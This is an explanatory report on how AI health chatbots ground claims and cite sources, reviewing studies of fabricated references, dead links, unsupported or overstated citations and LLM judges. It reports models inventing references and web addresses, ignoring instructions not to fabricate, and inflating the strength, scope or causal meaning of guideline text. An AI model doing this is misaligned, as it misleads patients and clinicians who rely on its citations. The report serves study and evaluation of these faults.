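# Grounding and Citation Faithfulness in AI Health Answers

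## How an AI health answer is put together and where its evidence comes from

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT is a language model set up for conversation. When someone asks a chatbot about a symptom, a blood test or a reading from a watch, the answer often cites a study or a guideline, or gives a percentile, which is the percentage of a measured group whose values are at or below the person's own. In a medical article, such details let a reader trace a statement to its source. They sometimes do so in a chatbot's answer too, but a model that has learned from medical writing can also produce citations and figures with no source behind them. Telling the difference requires some knowledge of what information the system had available when it wrote the sentence.

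### Who asks, and what the chatbots can read

More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), published in July. In January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* put the figure at 230 million, based on de-identified conversations. Both counts are the company's own, but US surveys also find wide use. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 2,480 US adults in May and found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) asked more broadly whether people ever use chatbots for any of eight health reasons, and 34% said yes. A quarter of all adults had used chatbots to try to find the cause of their symptoms, and a fifth had wanted help with lab results.

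Almost all of these users (95%) found the information at least somewhat helpful. Among people who use AI for health every month, 69% told KFF they could distinguish true from false information from a chatbot, compared with 51% of people who use it occasionally or never. The answers alone seem unlikely to justify that confidence, because a sentence based on a measurement looks the same on the screen as an unsupported one.

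Until recently, the only personal information the chatbot could use was what people typed or uploaded. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (Goldman, 2026) reported that in January 2026 OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health, which connects to medical records and wellness apps, to a small group of early users. In July, OpenAI launched it on the web and iPhone for adults across the United States, including those on the free plan. Users can link hospital records, One Medical (a primary care company), Function Health (which sells lab tests) and Apple Health, which stores health data on an iPhone. Android followed in November. The Android version connects through Google's Health Connect, which can pass on data from Garmin, Oura and WHOOP devices (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*). Other large companies are interested too. Kikuchi and colleagues cite press coverage of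 Microsoft's Copilot Health in March 2026, and Goldman notes that b.well, OpenAI's health data partner, had already announced a partnership with Google in October 2025.

Early testers of ChatGPT Health held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the separate area OpenAI had built for them, so the company now lets the model use connected data in any conversation if the user permits it. The model can therefore consult a user's medical record when answering a question about dinner, and may use no personal data when answering one about the heart. If an answer leaves out their data, users can type "@Health" in the message, according to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*.

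### Three origins of a claim

A health claim in a chatbot's answer can come from the model's training, from documents the system retrieves, or from tools that read personal data or do calculations.

Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's continuations resemble the text it learned from. Those numbers hold an imprecise blend of many documents, with no index to them. A model can state that smoking raises the risk of heart disease because that claim appears in a great many texts, but it cannot look up which ones. Models tend to get widely repeated facts right, but they are much less reliable on an exact cut-off for a narrow age group or a threshold that a committee changed last year. A model working from training alone generates a reference's author, journal and year in the same way as any other words, so it sometimes cites a paper that does not exist.

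In retrieval, the system sends a query to a search engine or a document library and places the pages or passages that come back in the model's context, which is the text available to the model while it writes. The model can then base its answer on a page that a person could also open. Retrieval doesn't guarantee this, because the model may still write a sentence from its training without using the page.

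Tools are programs that the model can call. One might fetch three months of heart rates from a database, and another might average them. Tool output is whatever a search, database query or calculation returns to the model. The tool log records every call made for one answer, with its inputs and outputs.

PHIA, a research system from Google, combines all three. *Transforming Wearable Data into Health Insights Using Large Language Model Agents* (Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2024) describes this assistant, which answers questions about data from fitness trackers. It works in a loop of three stages. In the first ("Thought"), the model plans its next step from the question and what it has found so far. In the second ("Act"), it either runs Python code on the user's data or searches the web, favouring reputable sites. In the third ("Observe"), the system adds the output to the context. The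 loop repeats until the model has enough to answer.

One of the questions Merrill and colleagues used to test PHIA was "Is my resting heart rate of 52 healthy for my age?" PHIA has two tables of data on each user, one of daily figures such as steps and hours of sleep, the other of individual activities such as a run. It can use code to check the 52 against the first table, but both tables describe only that user, so information about what is usual at that age has to come from a web search or from training. The team also tested a simpler version that wrote code in a single step and had no search. Any general medical statement in that version's answers could only have come from training.

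The PHIA paper describes numbers that come from code as "factual", which is fair for the arithmetic. Code can average thirty nights of sleep reliably, whereas a model that reads the numbers as text and estimates the average may get it wrong. But the model still chooses which column and dates to average, and a wrong choice gives a precise answer to a different question. To protect privacy, the model in PHIA sees only the result of the analysis, never the raw table. If the code computes only an average, the model gets no information about missing days or a change of device. Gaps are common enough in tracker data that the team copied real patterns of missing values into the artificial users they tested the system on.

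Consumer products can also work from incomplete or outdated data. ChatGPT receives only the Oura ring or WHOOP band data that the maker's app shares with Apple Health or another connected source. OpenAI warns that some figures, such as a sleep score, may be missing or calculated differently from those in the maker's app. A request can also return no data because the user never granted access to that category or because syncing has not finished. A medication list may still include a drug the patient has stopped taking, and OpenAI asks users to check important details against the original source.

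Most answers combine information from different sources, often within one sentence. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that her average of six hours and ten minutes of sleep is less than the seven hours adults need. The first number may come from her watch through a tool and the second from the model's training, but she has no way to tell.

### Grounding, truth, support and faithfulness

A claim is grounded if the system had evidence for it, which can be a source it read, a value a tool returned, or a calculation from these. Grounding is separate from truth, so a claim without such evidence is ungrounded even if it is true.

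Someone asks a chatbot that has no search tool what a normal resting heart rate is, and it replies that for most adults the rate is between 60 and 100 beats a minute. The claim is true, since that is the standard range, but it is ungrounded because the chatbot answered without reading or calculating anything. A grounded claim can also be false, as when a loose watch records a resting heart rate of 48 for a man whose heart beats 61 times a minute, and the chatbot repeats the figure exactly as its tool returned it.

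Even when a claim is true, grounding matters a great deal if the claim is about one person's heart or how that person ranks among others. No textbook contains those answers, and the reader cannot tell a lucky guess from a measurement. Grounding matters little for the 60-to-100 range, which any textbook can confirm. Someone with the tool log can also check grounding straight away, without first finding out whether the claim is true.

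Citation support means that the cited source backs every part of the sentence it is attached to. Suppose an answer says "brisk walking lowers blood pressure and prevents strokes" and cites a trial that measured only blood pressure. The trial is real and the first half of the sentence is fine, but the citation does not support the whole sentence. A sentence can also have citation support without being grounded. A model may recall from training the title of a real paper that it never opened during the conversation, and that paper may back the sentence in full.

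A citation is faithful if the answer rests on the cited source, rather than the source being attached afterwards to something the model would have said anyway. Suppose a model drafts, from training, the sentence that eating less salt lowers blood pressure, then searches for a paper that agrees, reads it, and adds the link. The paper supports the sentence, but the citation is unfaithful because the model would have kept the sentence and looked for a different link if the search had turned up a paper with the opposite result. An answer can also rest on a source that does not support it, as when a model reads a study of mice, builds its answer on that study, and writes that the treatment works in people.

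A patient who follows the salt link finds a source that supports the answer, and for that one sentence it makes no practical difference whether the source was found before or after the sentence was written. On a disputed question, however, a search for agreement will usually find a paper for either side, so the reader can't tell from a link found this way where the weight of the evidence lies. Faithfulness is also much harder to observe than support. Anyone with access to the source can test support by reading it. Testing faithfulness requires knowing how the answer was produced, either from the order of the calls in the tool log or, better, from an experiment in which the source is changed to see whether the answer changes too.

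### A constructed example: "How is my heart?"

The man in this example is invented, and so are his readings and the answer he gets. He is 45, has entered his age and sex in a health chatbot, and has connected his watch and a home blood pressure monitor. He asks, "How is my heart?", much the kind of question that *The Washington Post* put to ChatGPT Health in its own test. The chatbot tells him four things:

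- (a) His VO2 max of 36 puts him in the bottom 20% of men his age.
- (b) His resting heart rate has risen by 6 beats a minute in a year.
- (c) Under the American Heart Association guideline, his blood pressure of 132/84 calls for medication.
- (d) A 2024 study, which the answer names, shows that this pattern doubles his risk.

VO2 max is the most oxygen a person's body can use during hard exercise, in millilitres per kilogram of body weight per minute. A laboratory measures it with a breathing mask, while a watch estimates it from heart rate and movement. The two blood pressure numbers are the pressures in the arteries as the heart contracts and as it relaxes, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The American Heart Association, a US medical organisation, publishes guidelines for doctors on treating heart disease and high blood pressure.

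The tool log for the answer has three entries:

| Call | What the model asked for | What the tool returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Latest VO2 max | 36 ml/kg/min, an estimate from the watch |
| 2 | Resting heart rate over the past 12 months | Months 1 to 7, old watch: average 58 beats a minute. Months 8 to 12, new watch: average 64 beats a minute |
| 3 | All blood pressure readings | One reading, 132/84 mmHg |

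The log contains no reference table of other men's VO2 max values, no guideline text and no web search.

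## References that do not exist

The log contains no search, so the 2024 study in sentence (d) must have come from the model's training. The model may have recalled a real paper or written a fabricated citation, which is a reference to a work that does not exist.

### How a model makes up a reference

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. It calculates how likely each possible next piece is, given the text so far, picks one, and repeats. It writes references the same way. Suppose a model has just stated that exercise lowers resting heart rate and is about to cite a paper. It begins with a surname, most likely one that often appears in texts about exercise and the heart. The topic and surname then suggest a title in the usual wording of such papers, perhaps "Effects of endurance training on resting heart rate". That title makes a cardiology or sports medicine journal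 likely, and the journal and year narrow down the volume number.

The identifier usually comes last. It may be a DOI (a permanent code for a document) or a PMID (the number that the biomedical index PubMed gives each entry). A PMID's digits are unrelated to the paper's subject, so a model that hasn't memorised the number can only write one that looks right.

None of these steps checks that the paper exists, yet many references come out correct. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, noted that pure prediction might be expected to get every citation wrong, and suggested that the software tries to recognise references and copy them exactly. Repetition seems a simpler explanation. If thousands of texts cite a trial in the same words, one continuation is far more likely than the others at each step, and the model reproduces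 the reference exactly. With a rarely cited paper, several continuations are about equally likely, and the model can begin with one paper's details and end with another's.

The errors fit this account. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models without web search to fill in a missing reference in biomedical passages. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. Typically the first author was correct and the model had invented the rest. Writers often shorten an author list to the first author and "et al.", so models have probably seen the first author's name far more often than the others. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, found PMIDs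 that were wrong by a single digit and titles that blended those of similar studies.

Chatbots also seem to fabricate references more often on subjects with less literature to learn from. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested three chatbots on neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries. The chatbots fabricated 6.7% of their references on blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage, a subject with large trials, and half of their references on monitoring the brain with several instruments at once, which has no large randomised trials. Each figure comes from only 30 references, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

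A model could decline to give a reference when it has none. Seifi and Seyfi told three chatbots not to fabricate references, but all three did. The researchers attribute this partly to training on human ratings, which rewards confident, complete answers. Claude Opus 4.8, however, declined 52.1% of the requests from Topaz and colleagues, stating that it could not supply reliable bibliographic details. Of the other 25 models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 declined more than 3%.

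### Why search reduces the problem without ending it

Search puts the details of real papers in the model's context, which makes copying them the most likely continuation. This only works if the system searches. Bernstein and colleagues used the ordinary ChatGPT interface, where the software determines whether to search, and they could not tell which answers had used search.

A search may also find fewer papers than the user requested. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (2026) found no fabricated references in cardiology when the tools supplied up to ten per question. When the researchers requested longer lists, ChatGPT-5 fabricated ten references, 17% of the total. All ten came after the eleventh position in a list, and nine were on a single emerging topic. Perhaps the model fabricated references after it ran out of real papers it could find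 or remember, though the study did not test this.

AI systems can also invent web addresses. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links given by ten systems, most of them with web search. They counted a link as invented if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, had no copy. By that measure, each system invented between 3% and 13% of its links. The rate was 10.7% for deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, and 4.8% for the simpler systems. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may once have existed. However, none of the dead links from four OpenAI models had an archived copy, which suggests that these models composed addresses instead of copying them from search results.

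Health was a weak area in a second test by the same team. In healthcare and medicine, 17.4% of the links Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave did not open, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures include links to real pages that have since disappeared. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

A chatbot that retrieves a published paper and accurately copies one of its references can still cite something that doesn't exist, because some published papers now contain fabricated references. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), an audit led by Maxim Topaz found that one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated that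 four large collections of papers gained 146,932 such references in 2025. They also found that when preprints (papers posted before peer review) were later published in journals, 85.3% of their non-existent references remained in the journal version.

### How often it happens

The first counts of fabricated references date from 2023. Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write 84 short papers on general topics and looked up all 636 works cited. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 had fabricated 18%. In medicine, *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues, 2023) reports that of 115 references from GPT-3.5, 47% were fabricated, 46% were real but had wrong details, and 7% were entirely correct.

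Three studies from 2026 used newer models. Bernstein and colleagues turned 70 recommendations from American orthopaedic guidelines into questions, and five medical students asked ChatGPT-5 each one. They checked the 2,736 references against PubMed and found that 49.34% were free of any error. Only 28 of the 350 answers had entirely correct references. Seifi and Seyfi switched search off and requested ten references from 2020 or later on each of ten topics, for a total of 300. Topaz and colleagues collected 24,518 responses to 69 passages, also without search.

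| Study | Model | Search | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | ChatGPT-5 | Available | 7.13% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | DeepSeek-V3 | Off | 8% |
| | GPT-5.3 | Off | 27% |
| | Grok-4 | Off | 50% |
| Topaz and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 10.2% |
| | Five models released in 2026, pooled | Off | 35.3% |
| | All 26 models, pooled | Off | 55.4% |

A study in *BMJ Open* used questions closer to those the public asks. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes it in *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. In February 2025, researchers put 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to each of five chatbots. Experts rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic, and those on nutrition and athletic performance were the worst. The researchers designed the questions to draw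 out misinformation, so everyday questions might give better results.

They also asked the chatbots for scientific references, and the median completeness score was 40%. A reference to a real paper is also incomplete if details are missing, so the score does not mean that the chatbots invented the other 60%. But fabrication was common enough that no chatbot produced a fully accurate list, according to *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, a press release from the publisher, BMJ Group.

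### Why the rates differ

How often references are fabricated depends heavily on the model. *Trust, truth and transparency*, a study of AI answers about surgery, found that Grok 3 fabricated 34% of its references and Grok 4 none. Several of the fabricated references in the study had invented web addresses at real institutions such as the Mayo Clinic. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, whenever a developer had models of several sizes, the smallest gave the fewest verifiable references.

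The studies that reported 7% for ChatGPT-5 and 27% for GPT-5.3 differed in model, subject and prompt as well as in search, so search may not explain the gap. A fair test would be to ask one model the same questions with search on and then off, which Bernstein and colleagues did not do.

Prompts can make fabrication more likely. Topaz and colleagues required models to give a complete reference for a specific gap in a text. In 50 of their 69 passages, the reference they had removed was a known fabrication, so there may have been no real paper that fit. The models hardly ever repeated the earlier fabrication and usually invented a different one. A person who asks a chatbot whether magnesium helps with sleep leaves it free to cite any well-known paper, or none. The 35.3% for the 2026 models therefore shouldn't be taken as the rate in everyday health answers.

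A model can also have a low fabrication rate because it declines to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated references in 10.2% of all its responses, but in 21.3% of those that gave a reference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost always answered, had a fabrication rate of 13.0%.

Finally, the studies differ in what they count as fabricated. *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli, 2024) counted a reference as hallucinated if any two of its title, first author and year were wrong. A reference that gives a real paper's title but the wrong first author and year would therefore count as hallucinated, while Topaz and colleagues would count it as a real paper with errors.

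Bernstein and colleagues counted studies missing from PubMed as fabricated, which would have included any real article that PubMed doesn't index. They also found errors in 30.70% of titles but did not count most of these references as fabricated. Where a title blended two real ones, Topaz and colleagues would probably have found no match and called the reference fabricated. The 7.13% could therefore be too high or too low by the standard of the larger study.

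A wrong page number is a nuisance, but readers can still find the paper by its title. If the cited work does not exist, it provides no evidence for any result attributed to it.

### The existence check

The existence check is a way to find out whether a cited work is real. It has three steps:

1. Look up the identifier, if there is one, and see which paper it opens.
2. Compare that paper's title and authors with the reference.
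3. If the identifier is missing or wrong, search for the title, first in one database and then in another.

The second step matters because a working identifier can belong to another paper. One model in the test by Topaz and colleagues gave the exact title of a real cardiovascular study with the PMID of a paper on orthodontics. Someone who only clicked the link would have doubted a real study, while searching only for the title would have missed the wrong PMID. Many references have no identifier, including 54.1% of the 85 fabricated references that Seifi and Seyfi found. The Topaz-led audit of published papers checked only references with a PMID, which excluded 23% of references, according to HealthDay (2026).

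Searching by title requires some tolerance for small differences. Topaz and colleagues used a program that scores the similarity of two titles from 0 to 1. They treated a score of 0.90 or more as a possible match, which a person then reviewed. They found 548 real works from outside the biomedical literature in OpenAlex, one of the four databases they searched.

A real reference can fail a database search. When Zhao and colleagues ran 111 million references from scientific papers through their first search, 4.9% had no match. Many of these were websites and other non-academic sources, or titles that the software had misread. After two rounds of cleaning, 1.54% remained, and the team then searched for those in Google Scholar. Some real references still had no match, so the team used the unmatched rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed only the later increase to language models.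 A reference in a published paper that fails one search is therefore more likely to be real than invented. The same failure is much stronger evidence against a reference from a chatbot without search, because such chatbots fabricate references far more often.

The check can also pass a work that does not exist. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, even without a record of the work itself. A fabricated reference could eventually meet that standard if authors copy it from one another. Columbia Nursing, Topaz's own school, reports that other papers and systematic reviews already cite some of the fabricated references from the audit. A record of the work, preferably on the publisher's site, is safer evidence that it exists than a citation count.

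Asking a chatbot whether its citations are correct is not a reliable way to check them. Walters and Wilder list five early studies in which ChatGPT often answered this question wrongly. Models do better with a tool that tests their links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program for this, and all three ended with less than 1% dead links. For GPT-5.1, the share fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the program but kept proposing links already flagged as dead.

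### Checking sentence (d)

The man has some reason to suspect the reference is fabricated before he looks it up. A 2024 paper has had less time than an older one to be cited widely, so the model is less likely to have memorised its details. "This pattern" also combines a low VO2 max, a rising resting heart rate and one blood pressure reading, and few studies are likely to have examined all three together. He can't tell from measured fabrication rates whether this reference is real, because models without search fabricated anywhere from 8% to 50% of their references in neurocritical care alone.

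Suppose an answer gives a study's first author, title, journal and year, but no identifier. A reader can search for the title in PubMed and then in Google Scholar. If neither has it, the reader can look through the journal's issues from that year, as Walters and Wilder did for every reference they suspected. If it isn't there either, the study is almost certainly fabricated. If the title turns up with different authors or a different year, the study is real and the model got the details wrong.

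Sentence (d) would be ungrounded even with an exact match because, according to the log, the model did not open the paper for this answer. The man would still have to read the paper to find out whether it reports a doubled risk.

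## Real sources that do not support the sentence

A reference can be correct in every detail and still lead to a paper that does not support the sentence citing it. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI health misinformation, separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is suitable for what the user plans to do. A link under an answer often shows only that the source exists.

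Doctors seem more likely to follow AI advice when they think a citation supports it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians worked through written cases with advice from a language model, and their judgement that a citation supported the advice predicted whether they deferred to it. The researchers did not vary citation quality, so the study cannot show that the citations caused the deference. If citations do have that effect, one that only appears to support an answer would make bad advice more persuasive.

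### Measuring support

To measure support, an evaluator splits the answer into claims, pairs each claim with its citation, fetches the source, and decides whether the source backs the claim. A physician can make that decision, or so can an LLM judge, which is a language model that reads the claim and the source. Physicians' time is expensive, so large studies tend to use an LLM judge and have people check a sample of its decisions.

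Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, automated all four steps in a system called SourceCheckup. GPT-4 split each answer into claims, so a sentence on how often a gene variant leads to iron overload disease in men and in women became two claims. Some chatbots put a link after each statement and others list all their links at the end, which made it hard to match links to claims. The team therefore had GPT-4 compare every claim with every source in the answer, and counted a claim as supported if any one source backed it. This rule is generous because a claim can count as supported even if the link beside it leads to the wrong page and the right one is further down the list.

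Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *MedCite*, define two figures that summarise the verdicts on a medical answer:

- Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations, taken together, fully support.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support at least part of their statement.

Low recall means that many statements lack evidence. Low precision means that many links are useless to someone checking the answer. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about blood pressure with four statements and five citations:

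| Statement | What the cited sources contain | Fully supported? | Citations that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating less salt lowers blood pressure. | A: a trial with this result. B: a survey of how much salt people eat | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Brisk walking lowers blood pressure and prevents strokes. | C: a trial that measured only blood pressure | No | 1 of 1 |
| Alcohol raises blood pressure, and drinking less lowers it again. | D: evidence for the first half. E: evidence for the second half | Yes | 2 of 2 |
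| Poor sleep raises blood pressure. | No citation | No | None given |

Recall is 2 out of 4, or 50%, and precision is 4 out of 5, or 80%. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.62 here. The trial of brisk walking counts towards precision even though it contains nothing about strokes, so high precision alone does not mean the statements are safe to believe.

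SourceCheckup would give the same answer a different score, 67%. It would split the second and third statements into two claims each, making six claims in total, four of which have a source that supports them. Percentages from studies that split answers differently are therefore not directly comparable.

### SourceCheckup's results for earlier models

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, the published version of SourceCheckup, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) evaluated seven models on 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers lacked full support from their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half of the answers lacked full support.

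The 2024 preprint used 1,200 questions and five models, and its results help explain such figures. When GPT-4 used search, its sources supported 69% of its statements and fully supported 54% of its answers. Without search, the figures were 42% and 23%, partly because almost a third of the links did not open. But more than a fifth of the answers from GPT-4 with search cited no sources, even though the prompt asked for them. A good part of its shortfall therefore came from missing citations rather than misleading ones.

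Support also depended on the type of question. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 write a third of the questions from Mayo Clinic pages for patients and another third from posts on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where the public asks doctors questions. When GPT-4 used search, its sources fully supported close to 80% of its answers to the Mayo Clinic questions but only around 30% of its answers to the forum questions. A single page can often answer a Mayo Clinic question, while forum questions tend to be open-ended and need several sources. The questions people ask chatbots are probably more like the forum posts.

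The models in both versions are now at least a year and a half old, so these percentages describe an earlier generation.

### Fourteen models and four guidelines

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave newer models the harder task of following every claim with an exact quotation that proves it, so that a reader could check the answer without opening another document.

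The quotations had to come from four American guidelines. Three are from the American Heart Association, on preventing cardiovascular disease, high blood pressure and cholesterol, and one is from the American Diabetes Association, on diabetes care. GPT-4o mini wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections, 222 in total: a plain request for a fact, a question about an invented patient, and a question about how to discuss a decision with a patient. One model selected the relevant sections for each question, and all fourteen models received the same sections, so differences between them came from how they wrote and quoted, not from how well they searched. These conditions were favourable because every question had an answer somewhere in the guidelines.

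The team then put each sentence that made a clinical claim through three checks:

1. Does the sentence have a citation? A citation counted only for the nearest claim before it.
2. Does the quotation appear word for word in the cited section? A program compared the two, allowing for differences in formatting and for an ellipsis in the middle.
3. Does the quotation prove every point in the sentence? An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, decided this from the question, the sentence and its quotations alone.

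A claim that failed one check did not go on to the next, so each percentage below is a share of all the model's claims. The last column also includes claims whose missing evidence was found in a later search of the same sections.

| Model | Claims | Has a citation | Has a verbatim quotation | Fully supported | After a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
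| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini lost many claims at the first two checks. Thirty-one percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations did not match the guideline. GPT-4.1 mini's low score is partly a result of the rule, which credited citations at the end of an answer only to the last claim. The model tended to put all its citations there. When the team let a citation cover up to five claims before it, the share of GPT-4.1 mini's claims with a citation rose from 49.6% to 86.3%.

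### Accurate quotations that prove half a sentence

Most of Claude Opus 5's claims failed the third check. All 1,065 of its quotations matched the guideline text, and 98.0% of its claims had at least one quotation. But the judge found full support for only 244 of the 658 claims (37.1%) and partial support for another 399. Only two quotations failed to support any part of their claim, and no quotation contradicted its claim.

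In one of these partly supported claims, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting from the 12th week, to lower her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation covered the dose and the purpose but not the starting week.

Zhang and colleagues call this an unsupported addition. They also counted sentences that made a recommendation sound firmer than it is (strength inflation), applied it to people outside the intended group (scope inflation), or turned an association into a cause (causal upgrade). Sentence (d), from the invented answer about the man's heart, could combine several of these errors. Suppose the 2024 study it mentions is real, but the researchers followed women over 60 and found that heart attacks were twice as common among those with a low VO2 max. Telling a 45-year-old man that "this pattern"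 doubles his risk would apply the result to a different sex and age group and turn an association into a cause. It would also include his heart rate and blood pressure in the pattern, although they were not part of the study.

GPT-5.4 reached 75.6% with the same sections and instructions. It wrote shorter sentences, which contain less that needs support. Among claims with a valid quotation, 29% of GPT-5.4's had 35 words or more, compared with 52% of Claude Opus 5's. But GPT-5.4 also did better on sentences of similar length. It fully supported 81% of its claims under 25 words and 72% of those with 35 words or more, compared with 59% and 28% for Claude Opus 5. If Claude Opus 5 had written GPT-5.4's mix of short and long sentences and kept its own success rate at each length, its share of quoted claims with full support would have risen from 38% to about 45%, compared with 77% for GPT-5.4.

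The amount of quoted text does not explain the rest of the gap either. GPT-5.4 quoted an average of about 260 characters per claim, and Claude Opus 5 quoted about 285. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.4 either kept its claims closer to the passages it quoted or picked passages that covered more of each claim.

The instructions also affected the scores, because they asked for a "short" quotation. When the team asked instead for a quotation that supports every point of the claim, Claude Opus 5's score rose to 54.0% and GPT-5.4's to 88.2%. Scores also varied between runs. In two repeats of the original test, Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2%, and GPT-5.4 scored 81.3% and 78.5%, so the main figure for each model is the lowest of its three runs.

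### What the search for better quotations found

An unsupported addition can come from the model's training or from a part of the guideline that the model read but did not quote. To see how often the model had read the evidence, the team gave an LLM judge all the sections the model had read and asked it to copy a passage that states the missing detail. A program then confirmed that the passage was in the guideline. The search covered 345 claims by Claude Opus 5 and found a passage for 316 of them, which raised the model's share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%.

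Most of the missing evidence was in Claude Opus 5's context when it wrote the answer. A reader with the full sections could have confirmed these claims, and the main weakness was the choice of quotations rather than invented medical claims. The 85.1% may be a little too high, because no second judge confirmed that the new passages supplied the missing evidence. Even if the figure is right, the model may have taken the details from its training rather than from those passages.

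After the search, 98 of Claude Opus 5's claims still lacked full support. In 54 of them, the model had overstated the strength, scope or causal meaning of the quoted text. These overstatements are more worrying than a missing quotation because the sentence itself has to change. They made up 8.2% of Claude Opus 5's claims and 4.5% of GPT-5.4's.

None of these percentages measures medical accuracy, since the guideline itself may be out of date.

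### How reliable are LLM judges?

The 2024 version of SourceCheckup used GPT-4 to judge whether sources supported statements, so GPT-4's errors affect the results. Three doctors rated 284 pairs of statements and sources to check its judgments. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors about as often as the doctors agreed with each other (81% to 88% of the pairs, compared with 83% to 88%). The doctors also reviewed 110 pairs that GPT-4 had marked as unsupported and confirmed 105.

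Two members of the *Verifiable by Construction* team labelled 70 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. One agreed with the judge on 91.4% of the claims and the other on 88.6%. In all 14 disagreements, the person was more lenient than the judge. Of the 30 claims the judge had called partly supported, one person accepted four as fully supported and the other five. If that rate held for each model's partly supported claims, Claude Opus 5's score would rise from 37.1% to about 46% and GPT-5.4's from 75.6% to about 79%. The sample is small, but leniency on this scale would leave most of the gap in place.

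Replacing the judge can change the numbers more than that. With Grok 4.3 as the judge, the share of quoted claims with full support fell from 37.8% to 29.6% for Claude Opus 5 and from 76.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5 mini's verdicts were close to DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. GPT-5.4 stayed far ahead of Claude Opus 5 with every judge, so their ranking is more reliable than either percentage.

A judge also needs information about the sources. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a test in which several LLM judges rated how verifiable texts on rare diseases were. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.09, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. Alpha rose to 0.89 when the judges received a report on which PubMed entries existed, what their titles were and whether they were relevant. Without the report, the judges rated whether a text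 looked well referenced.

An LLM judge that is good at checking whether a source supports a sentence is not necessarily good at judging other things. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five LLM judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. The paper recommends testing a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, because a judge that recognises missing facts may still be poor at recognising unsafe treatment.

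Some researchers and clinicians might object that "partly supported" is too harsh when the missing step is obvious. For example, a source might state that a drug is not recommended for patients whose eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is below 30, and the answer might tell a patient with an eGFR of 72 that the dose can stay the same. When researchers checked the judge for *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a medical reasoning system, physicians accepted 82% of such one-step inferences and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%.

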